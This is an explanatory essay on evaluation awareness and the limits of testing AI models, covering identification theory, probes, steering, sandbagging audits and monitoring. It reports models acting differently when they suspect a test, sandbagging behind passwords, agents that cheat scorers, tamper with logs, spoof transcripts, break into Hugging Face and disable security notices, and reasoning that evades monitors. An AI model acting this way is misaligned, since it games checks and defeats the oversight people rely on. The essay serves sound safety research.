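If GPT-6 Astra noticed signs of a simulation in AISI's hacking scenarios, its attempt rate in a real network could be higher or lower than the 29 percent observed. Running the same scenarios thousands more times would make the 29 percent more precise, but would not show whether the rate in a real network is higher or lower.

Evaluation awareness is a system's use of cues to tell whether it is being tested. The cue might be made-up data, a tool that gives inconsistent answers, or an obstacle that looks deliberately placed. Testers who suspect a problem in a rare condition such as snow, discussed in "What a record without accidents leaves open", can test the system in that condition. But if a system behaves badly only outside tests, more tests of the same kind will not reveal it, because each one contains the same cues.

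Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the standard laboratory emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during that test. Repeating the test on more cars would only have produced more passes. Researchers found the difference by fitting cars with portable equipment and driving them on ordinary roads, where nitrogen oxide emissions were up to 35 times the American limit. Driving on the road did not produce the signs that the software used to detect a test. The road measurements did not explain the difference, and finding the software took further work.

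### A cue that comes with every test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats behaviour that depends on being tested as a problem of identification. A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any cue it can observe that is correlated with the way it is being tested, such as the use of a particular benchmark. The cue need not be reliable, and the system need not intend to deceive. A model that has merely learned to refuse requests worded like those in a safety benchmark also fits the definition, and the benchmark cannot distinguish it from a model that behaves well only under observation.

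The indistinguishability set contains every possible system that would produce the same distribution of test results as the real one. Passing the test shows only that the real system belongs to this set. Santos-Grueiro's Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
- The possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on the cue.
- Two of the possible systems behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some other situation.

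By the theorem, no test limited to those situations can tell the two systems apart. To prove it, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a test conversation as a product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the system's replies, averaged over the values of the cue. All of these probabilities are the same for both systems, so any given set of results is as likely from one system as from the other.

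The conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption, and the proof does not need the second. The same proof would apply to two X-ray models that differ only on a scanner nobody tested. The cue explains why such pairs can remain indistinguishable as the test grows. New test situations normally expose some differences between systems, but they can't expose a difference that appears only when the cue is absent. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and does not claim that tests are useless or that a system that passes is deceiving anyone.

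The paper also limits how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ. Let R record whether a conversation is a test or real use, with equal chances of each, and let Z now stand for everything the system observes. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. In natural units,

largest difference in the rate of any behaviour ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

Suppose that tests and real conversations differ only in one phrase, which appears in 60 percent of tests and 40 percent of real conversations. The mutual information is then about 0.020, so the rates of misconduct in the two settings can differ by at most √0.040, or about 20 percentage points. A system that misbehaves whenever the phrase is missing would reach this limit, with misconduct in 40 percent of tests and 60 percent of real conversations. If the phrase appeared in 51 percent of tests and 49 percent of real conversations,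 the limit would be 2 points. Testers can therefore rule out a large difference by removing such cues, even if they know nothing about how the system works.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in every test layout, but in only half of the layouts in use. One agent is careful everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are scarce. Each agent made 100,000 trips under both test and use conditions.

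| Failure rate | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Agent that takes shortcuts | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The tests produced nine failures for the careful agent and eight for the other. A tester who suspected that the guardrails were affecting the results could remove some, which would make this an ordinary stress test. Removing a cue from a language model's test is harder because testers may not know which details the model responds to.

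### A small model with a switch

To show that a real language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to output the label "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and "comply" when told that it was in ordinary use. On new prompts with the same announcements, it gave the intended label every time. A tester who always announced the evaluation would have seen only the "refuse" label.

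Santos-Grueiro then reworded the announcements without changing their meaning.

| Meaning of the reworded announcement | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (1,440 cases) | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Ordinary use (1,440 cases) | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model gave the intended label in only 459 of the 2,880 cases, or 15.9 percent. Santos-Grueiro concludes that perfect results under one form of announcement are weak evidence of how a model will behave under another. The table also shows that the model responded in nearly the same way to both kinds of announcement, so it had learned to react to particular words rather than to tests in general.

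The experiment shows that such a model is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Santos-Grueiro argues that because the switch was easy to train, we cannot rely on training to favour simpler models that lack one. This is a fair reply to the claim that a switch could never survive training, but every training example in this experiment rewarded the switch, which ordinary training may not do.

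### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Reports of evaluation awareness often merge three findings: that a model can tell tests from real use, that it writes that it is in a test, and that its behaviour changes as a result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the importance of keeping them separate.

Suppose that Model A writes "this looks like a test" in 60 of 100 tests, but misbehaves in 5 percent of cases both in tests and in use. Model B never mentions tests, and misbehaves in none of the tests but in 5 percent of cases in use. Model B's test results understate how often it misbehaves in use, while Model A's are accurate, even though only Model A appears to be aware of the tests.

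Most published figures on models' awareness of being tested count what models write in their reasoning, the text that many of them produce before answering. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that awareness expressed this way rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models.

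How often models treat a task as a test also depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5 percent of cases under every condition. Counting written remarks can also miss awareness that a model does not express. Anthropic noted in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document that describes the model's safety tests, that the model did not always put its awareness into words.

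Li and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI, directly measured how well models recognise tests. They showed models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation served a real need. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC, the chance that a random test scored higher than a random real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models. Among each of the three companies' closed models, the newest had the highest AUC.

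These figures imply a minimum amount of usable information. Let x be the largest gap, over all possible cut-off scores, between the share of tests above the cut-off and the share of real conversations above it. The AUC can then be at most

1 − (1 − x)²/2

If a model distinguishes tests from real conversations with an AUC of 0.89, there is a threshold at which it flags at least 53 percentage points more of the tests than of the real conversations. A model that behaved well only when it flagged a test could therefore misbehave in at least 53 percentage points more of these real conversations than of the tests.

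The measurement does not show that any model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it works. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. Every model they compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and among real conversations, the model that wrote the transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in scores.

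According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs inside the model linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 percent. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, or carry it out because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Both transcripts would count towards the 43 percent, but the refusal would make the model look safer than it is, and the compliance would make it look more dangerous.

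### Experiments that change what a model knows about the test

Researchers can find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing what it knows about the test and keeping everything else the same. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, after they noticed that six models unexpectedly did worse in a safety test than in comparable real situations.

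Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a test of whether programming agents respect warnings, and compares the results with real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The agents' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in the real cases. The agents wrote that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones.

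An agent succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its materials. An agent that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction will presumably ignore it. These figures alone do not prove that the wrong guess caused the failures, because the harder cases may also have been more confusing.

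Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed the information they gave the agents. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other. So the agents' behaviour depended on what they thought the test measured. Their poor test results made them look less safe than they were in use, although the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

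The plain announcement had no effect. The agents may behave the same way whether or not they know they are being tested, or they may have already recognised most of the tests without being told. Adding a cue cannot distinguish these explanations if the cue is redundant.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did find a large effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. When peralice added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The result is compatible with that of Hsu and Arnesen, because the line revealed both that the task was a test and what the test measured.

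Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other planted opportunities. But it exploited an accidental flaw in a task from a public benchmark. A developer who used only planted opportunities might therefore overestimate the model's honesty. The evidence is thin, since peralice spent only a few days on the work and calls it very tentative.

Researchers can also suppress the signals inside a model that represent awareness of a test (see "Evidence from inside the model and from its records"). Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card reporting that suppressing one such signal moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. With the signal suppressed, the model behaved worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 normally do, but better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of similar tests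 on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception. Test results may therefore be misleading about some kinds of conduct and accurate about others.

In some experiments, researchers tell models whether anyone is monitoring them. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes one in which Manodeep Ray and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. On average, the models followed the rule 5 to 50 percentage points more often when a cue suggested monitoring. The models were mostly small or old, and an explicit statement about monitoring is a much stronger cue than most tests contain. The experiment shows that perceived oversight can affect conduct, but not how often models infer oversight without being told.

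However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A high rate of test awareness is therefore a reason to measure how that awareness affects behaviour, but it cannot replace that measurement.

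### Tests that resemble real use

Developers can respond to evaluation awareness by making tests more realistic, which reduces the information that Santos-Grueiro's bound depends on. They can start from real conversations, with names and private details removed, and simulate what happens next. But models have become better at noticing flaws. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that a test that looked realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Infobae notes that inconsistent answers from a simulated tool can reveal a simulation even when it is built from a real conversation.

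A model can also recognise a test from the situation it presents. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's tasks is a test, and an unprotected password appears in half of the tests but in only 1 in 10,000 real tasks.

| Out of 10 million tasks | Total | With an unprotected password |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Real tasks | 9,990,000 | 999 |

When a model finds such a password, it is in a test 5,000 times out of 5,999, or 83 percent of the time. This would be true even if every test were a perfect copy of a real task.

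But in that case the test would still give the right answer. If nothing else separates the tests from the 999 real tasks with a password, the model has the same reason to suspect a test in both and will behave the same way. Suspecting a test distorts the results only if the model can tell a test from a real case of the same kind. A tester should therefore compare how often the model mentions tests in test cases and in real ones, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A high rate in test cases does not by itself show that the results are misleading, because the rate may be just as high in real ones.

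Tests may be hardest to make realistic where realism matters most. AISI, for example, could not let GPT-6 Astra attack real software projects. Testers may also decide that they can't trust the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### Monitoring after release

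Driving on the road exposed Volkswagen's cars, and the equivalent for an AI system is monitoring it in real use. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Infobae recounts a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include automatic security notices and switched them off. The case also shows that an agent with enough access may disable the monitoring.

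Developers can test monitoring systems on misconduct they have already found. OpenAI tested a new system by replaying a small set of situations from its own internal use in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The system caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. This result is evidence about kinds of misconduct OpenAI already knew about, and weaker evidence about actions that no monitor has yet recognised.

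Monitoring also needs enough relevant cases. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 tasks offers an agent a chance to steal data, and that a company monitors a million tasks without finding a theft. Only about 100 tasks offered the chance, so by the 3/n rule the agent could still steal in up to about 3 percent of such cases. A hundred independent tests without a theft would give the same limit, but applying it to real use would depend on the agent having mistaken the tests for real use. The limit from monitoring holds only if the monitor would have recognised every theft.

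A model may also behave better because it expects monitoring, as in the experiment by Ray and colleagues. If the company monitors all use, this does not bias the results, because users get the same behaviour that the company observes. The results become biased if some customers run the model without monitoring and the model can tell. Watching the monitored customers more closely would not show how the model behaves for the others.

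Outsiders usually can't make these comparisons, because the company holds the records of real use. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a partial remedy. Staff from Transluce, an independent research organisation, will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Their findings could show whether the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found in one test also exists in others.

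## Evidence from inside the model and from its records

An engineer who could read the software in Volkswagen's cars would have found the cheating switch without testing a car. A language model contains no such readable program. It consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and its layers compute thousands more, called activations, for every word it processes. White-box evidence uses these internal numbers as well as inputs and outputs. Santos-Grueiro argues that distinguishing systems that behave identically in every test would require this kind of information. Developers also keep records that outsiders rarely see, such as a model's written reasoning, logs of its actions and the data it learned from.

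### Probes and their error rates

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether some condition holds. To build one for snow in the driverless car example, engineers would run the car's model on trips already labelled as snowy or dry and record the activations at one layer. They would then choose a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for snowy trips and low for dry ones. On a new trip, the probe classifies the trip as snowy if the sum is above a threshold. The same method also applies to conditions that outsiders can't see, such as whether a model is treating a task as a test.

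Probes make two kinds of mistake. Let α₁ be the sensitivity, the share of cases with the condition that the probe flags, and α₀ the specificity, the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of cases with the condition, the share q that the probe flags is on average

q = α₁p + (1 − α₀)(1 − p) = γp + (1 − α₀), where γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1

Srivastava calls γ the probe's quality. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that flags cases by tossing a coin. Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

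p = (q − (1 − α₀)) / γ

Suppose α₀ and α₁ are both 0.9, so γ is 0.8, and the probe flags 34 percent of trips. The corrected estimate is (0.34 − 0.10)/0.80, or 30 percent. Without any snow, the probe would still flag 10 percent of trips.

The correction works only if the engineers know the probe's error rates, and for a rare condition they have to know them very precisely. If 1 in 1,000 trips is snowy, the probe flags 10.08 percent of all trips. Engineers who believe the specificity is 91 percent when it is actually 90 will estimate that 1.3 percent of trips are snowy, about thirteen times the true share. If they believe it is 89 percent, their estimate will be negative. They normally measure the error rates on labelled examples, but a distribution shift can change a probe's error rates, just as it can a model's.

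### Do probes escape the limits of black-box testing?

The average loss in use, which Srivastava calls the deployment risk, is

R = pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀

where p is now the share of real cases with the dangerous condition, ℓ₁ is the average loss in those cases and ℓ₀ the average loss in all others. Srivastava's Theorem 8.3 states that a tester with a probe can estimate R from m cases of real use and another m test cases, if

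m ≥ (18 / (γ²ε_R²)) · log(12/η)

Here ε_R is the largest error the tester will accept, η is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it, and log is the natural logarithm. With γ = 0.8 and both ε_R and η at 0.05, m is 11,250 × 5.48, or about 61,700.

The formula does not include ε, the probability of the dangerous condition in a test, and Srivastava concludes that probes bypass the limits on black-box testing (see "What a record without accidents leaves open"). But the comparison changes two things at once. The black-box tester has only test cases, while the tester with the probe also has cases from real use. Given the same access, a black-box tester could simply average the observed losses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its true value, gives the number of cases this takes:

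m ≥ log(2/η) / (2ε_R²) = 3.69 / 0.005 ≈ 738

The theorem requires 61,700 cases, more than 80 times as many as the 738 real trips. Its constant of 18 is loose, as Srivastava acknowledges, so a probe might need far fewer cases. Still, the gain in the theorem comes from access to real use. If the unsafe car crashes whenever it snows and 30 percent of trips are snowy, 738 real trips will include about 220 crashes, which will reveal the danger without a probe.

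The theorem also rests on a faulty correction. Besides correcting p, Srivastava uses the probe's error rates to correct the estimates of ℓ₁ and ℓ₀. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 trips are snowy and end in a crash, and the rest go well. A probe with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity divides the trips as follows.

| | Trips | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reports snow | 1,800 | 900 | 50% |
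| Probe reports no snow | 8,200 | 100 | 1.2% |

Srivastava's formulas turn these two rates into a crash rate of (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1.2)/0.8, or about 56 percent, in snow, and (0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 50)/0.8, or about −5 percent, on dry roads. Combined, these give a risk of 1.2 percent, but the true risk is 10 percent. More data would not help, because the table already contains the exact expected numbers. The formulas are wrong because they omit a step in the proof, which multiplies each group's crash rate by the group's size.

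With the group sizes included, the correction gives the right answers, 100 percent in snow and zero on dry roads. But the overall risk always equals all crashes divided by all trips, whatever the probe's error rates. Once a tester can observe losses in real use, the probe adds nothing to the estimate of overall risk, though it can still help show where the losses occur.

### Harm that nobody has seen yet

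Testers cannot average losses they cannot see. A borrower may default years after a bad loan decision, and a company may never notice that an agent copied its customer data. A probe could help testers count how often a dangerous condition occurs without waiting for harm to become visible.

Suppose a company suspects that an agent steals data when it registers that nobody is monitoring it. In staged tests, the agent steals in 20 percent of cases when this condition is present and never when it is absent. In real use, a probe for the condition with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity flags 14 percent of tasks. Correcting for the probe's errors, the condition is present in an estimated (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80, or 5 percent, of tasks. The estimated rate of theft is therefore 20 percent of 5 percent, or 1 in 100 tasks. If the staged tests have already established the losses, the company needs at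 most 738/0.64, or about 1,150, real tasks to match the precision in Srivastava's example.

This estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same way in staged and real cases when the condition is present, and that the probe's error rates stay the same. The tests must also include the condition. If no test contains snow, the car's activations in snow are never recorded, and no probe can show how the car would drive in it. The theorem's formula has no term for whether the tests include the condition, although its proof takes the losses from test cases.

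Models sometimes recognize during a test that they are being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes to predict, from the activations that matter for a decision, whether a model is in a test or in real use. If a probe consistently does better than chance, this information is available to the model, however well the model behaves. But this does not show that the model uses it. A probe may also detect from the activations whether a text is in capital letters, even if this doesn't affect the model's answer.

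To find out whether a signal affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the signal. They can compare activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, take the average difference as a direction, and add it to or subtract it from the activations while the model works. This method, called steering, can be used to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. But steering can create behaviour as well as reveal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct that was not part of their behaviour. Because of this risk, it is important that Anthropic compared its suppression experiments with random changes of the same kind.

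### Audits with a planted secret

A developer cannot easily tell whether an audit of an ordinary model missed something, because nobody knows what there was to find. Researchers therefore test audits by planting a secret in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic researchers ran an early audit of this kind in 2025, with teams that had different levels of access. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded the model.

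That audit did not test whether the teams would also accuse an innocent model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder audit at AISI that tested this. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Two scored lower on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

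| | Methods available | Working time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Reading transcripts, prompting, probes | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Phase 2 | Training the models as well | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team accused all three benign models and missed one of the sandbaggers. This was worse than tossing a coin for each model, which would have got two or three right on average. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so their test results looked like those of a model that lacked the ability. Probes for deception correctly pointed to one sandbagger on many tests, but the benign models' double negatives also triggered them, so true and false alarms looked alike to the blue team.

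Training separated the two possibilities better. After learning from a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagger performed at its full ability on that test. Some benign models improved too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. But a regulator can use this method to find out how capable a model is without deciding whether it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that underperform because of a password may be easier to unlock than those that do so for their own reasons. The audit also had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too few to give reliable detection rates.

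Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the audit many times. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

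| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that got the audited model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that wrote the beginnings of the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Tools that read or changed the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confession. In one case, the planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, and no internal tool helped. When the helper model got the model under investigation to write users' messages, that model invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic.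 The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model.

An auditor who can read a model's activations and also talk to it has all the evidence available to one who can only talk to it. More access therefore can't make a property less identifiable, but it can make an investigation worse if the auditor spends time on misleading signals. In AuditBench, agents often ignored useful tools, followed false leads or failed to turn a good clue into the right guess, though a more capable agent might do better.

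The 58 percent success rate is also not a reliable estimate of the chance that an audit of a commercial model would find a hidden behaviour. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a model that has none. The auditor had ten guesses, so nearly every successful investigation included some wrong ones, and a real auditor would have to check them all. Behaviours that emerge during ordinary training may also be harder to find than those researchers planted with a short round of extra training.

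A newer approach uses the way a model learns as evidence. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a model to bring out a suspected behaviour, using examples that resemble it. The auditor doesn't need to know what normally triggers the behaviour, but must suspect the right kind. The paper presents the method as a proof of concept and gives no rates for missed behaviours or false alarms.

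### More than one explanation for the same network

Examining a network's internals can leave open how it produces a behaviour, because several explanations may fit. Interpretability researchers look for explanations in two main ways. They may search for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what it computes, or they may start with a candidate algorithm and look for its intermediate steps in the activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested both approaches and found that neither led to a unique answer. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the same causal tests.

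This can easily happen when a network has duplicate parts. For example, a network that reads X-rays might have two units that each respond to a shadow on the lung, and report a tumour if either is active. An engineer who kept either unit alone would reproduce every diagnosis, and so would have a circuit that explains the behaviour perfectly. But if the engineer disabled that circuit to remove the behaviour, the network would make the same diagnoses using the other unit.

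Changing the activations does not always settle the question either. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, by storing each in its own unit and then summing all three at once. One researcher claims that it computes a + b and then adds c, and another that it computes b + c and then adds a. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 9. When the first researcher changes the first two units so that they total 10 instead of 5, the output becomes 14, as that theory predicts. When the second changes the last two units so that they total 1 instead of 7, the output becomes 3, also as predicted. Both theories will pass every test of this kind, although the network computes neither subtotal.

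A hospital doesn't need to know which theory of the addition is right, because the theories agree on every output. The choice between two explanations does matter if they imply different behaviour with a new scanner, after an update or after an attempted repair. Several circuits might also be versions of one mechanism, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes measuring how close two implementations are, because a strict test only shows whether they match.

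Probes can rely on an incidental feature, just as the X-ray models relied on a scanner's mark. If deceptive answers in the labelled examples also contain more double negatives, a probe that has learned to detect double negatives will look like a good deception probe. Engineers can separate the two by using honest answers full of double negatives and deceptive answers without any, but only if they think to do so. AISI's red team thought of this, but the blue team had no way of knowing.

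### What transcripts add to a score

Much of the most useful evidence in developers' files is ordinary text. The transcript of an agent's work on a task includes the commands it ran, the answers it received and, for many models, the reasoning it wrote, whereas a score records only the result.

In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

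| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Suppose a model solves 4 of 10 long tasks honestly, cheats on 4 and fails 2. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 67 percent if the analyst excludes the tasks where the model cheated. Only the first rate is below the 50 percent that defines the horizon.

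Someone who had only the scores would have thought the model could do weeks of human work. Evaluators can recognise the cheating from the transcripts, but how they should count it depends on what they want to know. Cheating is a failure if they are measuring what the model can do honestly, but evidence of skill if they are measuring how well it can get around restrictions. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

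METR also learned from OpenAI about incidents in which the model had misbehaved and tried to conceal it. METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so visible, since monitoring that catches small offences would probably catch serious ones too. But it warned that it might become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Detected misconduct can fall because the model misbehaves less or because monitors miss more. METR noted that testing before release cannot distinguish between these explanations, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

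### Working out why agents attacked Hugging Face

Transcripts can also help explain an action after it happens. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI, trying to work out for themselves what the agents had done.

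The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They worked in separate sandboxes, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, sometimes by tampering with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked.

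The break-in alone would fit other motives, such as stealing the answers. The motive matters for prevention because moving the answers elsewhere might stop agents that want to steal them, but not agents trying to learn how to fool the scorer. The messages and reasoning narrowed the possible motives because they recorded what the agents were looking for at each step.

But these records are text that the agents produced and had reasons to falsify. noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, a figure that can include only detected falsifications. Investigators can put more trust in records that the agents could not alter, such as network traffic logs kept on a separate machine, and can check the transcripts against them.

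### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

A transcript is most informative if it includes the model's written reasoning for its actions, called its chain of thought. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models". The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability by how much incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour its chain of thought contains. OpenAI measured it both in ordinary conditions and in tests that gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

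Suppose an older model misbehaves in 20 of 10,000 tasks and its reasoning reveals the misbehavior in 90 percent of these cases. A monitor that reads the reasoning will flag 18 tasks. If a newer model misbehaves just as often but its reasoning reveals this only 45 percent of the time, the monitor will flag 9, and the newer model will seem to misbehave half as often. In OpenAI's simulated programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether this effect helps explain the difference depends partly on whether the flags relied on the models' reasoning or on their actions, which are harder to leave out of a record.

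OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. However, the evidence of evasion came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

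Future models may leave less written reasoning to examine. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before it writes anything. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning left no readable trace. Engineers could still apply probes to such a model's activations, but the probes' error rates would be harder to establish, because engineers often use written reasoning to decide which examples to label as deceptive.

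### Training data and development records

Training data can reveal a risk before anyone has tested the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a language model could pick out training examples planted to create a hidden behaviour that black-box audits largely missed. It did so less precisely when those examples made up a smaller share of the data. This kind of screening relies on the data looking suspicious, and much of the risk may come from data that look harmless.

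*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset looked ordinary, but Anthropic found after release that it had made the model more dishonest. To study such cases, Ye and colleagues built a system that searches for ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects. The system wrote or selected sets of about 150 prompts and answers, trained a small model on each set, and checked whether a target behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, became more common. The search produced 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours.

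Ye and colleagues then tested how well readers could predict the effects of 64 datasets. Machine learning researchers were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86 percent. The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to foresee, so people would probably do better on typical training data. But the result shows that readers can fail to predict what a dataset will do even when a developer discloses every line of it.

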